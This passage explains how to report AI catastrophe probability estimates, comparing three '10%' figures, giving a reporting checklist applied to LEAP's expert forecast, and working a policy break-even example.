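Without those details, a headline could describe three very different results as "a 10% risk from AI". In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median of 10% for extinction or a similar loss of human power, with no deadline. Kauk got a median of 10% by putting the same question to language models. LEAP's experts, assuming rapid progress, gave 10% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

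Anyone who publishes such a number should report:

- the exact question, including the deadline and any assumptions
- who answered and when, how the organisers chose them, and how many people declined
- whether people answered in percentages or odds, and any examples they saw first
- the prior and the later evidence, listed separately so that readers can spot anything counted twice
- the pooling rule, and the result under at least one other rule
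- the range of individual answers, and how far the result moves when the assumptions change
- which events would change the number, and what it would be after each one

The table applies this list to the LEAP figure, using the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results.

| Item | What the announcement gives |
|---|---|
| Exact question | By 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 |
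| Who answered | LEAP's experts, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, but not how many |
| Response scale | Nothing |
| Prior and evidence | Some reasons, such as that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but no starting figure |
| Pooling rule | The median, with no alternative |
| Range | No spread of answers |
| What would change it | Slow progress instead of rapid progress would lower it to 2% |

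The announcement refers readers to LEAP's website for details of the questions, but people who quote the figure will often copy only the 10%. The assumption of rapid progress is the most important thing they could leave out.

Suppose the 500-unit loss in our example is a catastrophe of this size, and an official is considering the stricter measure, which breaks even at a risk of 4%. The measure is worth adopting if progress is rapid and the risk is 10%, but not if progress is slow and the risk is 2%. If these were the only two possibilities, the official should adopt it if the chance of rapid progress is above 25%. LEAP's experts gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress, but the official can't compare it with this threshold because it is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" in 2030. The official would have to ask them how likely rapid progress is.
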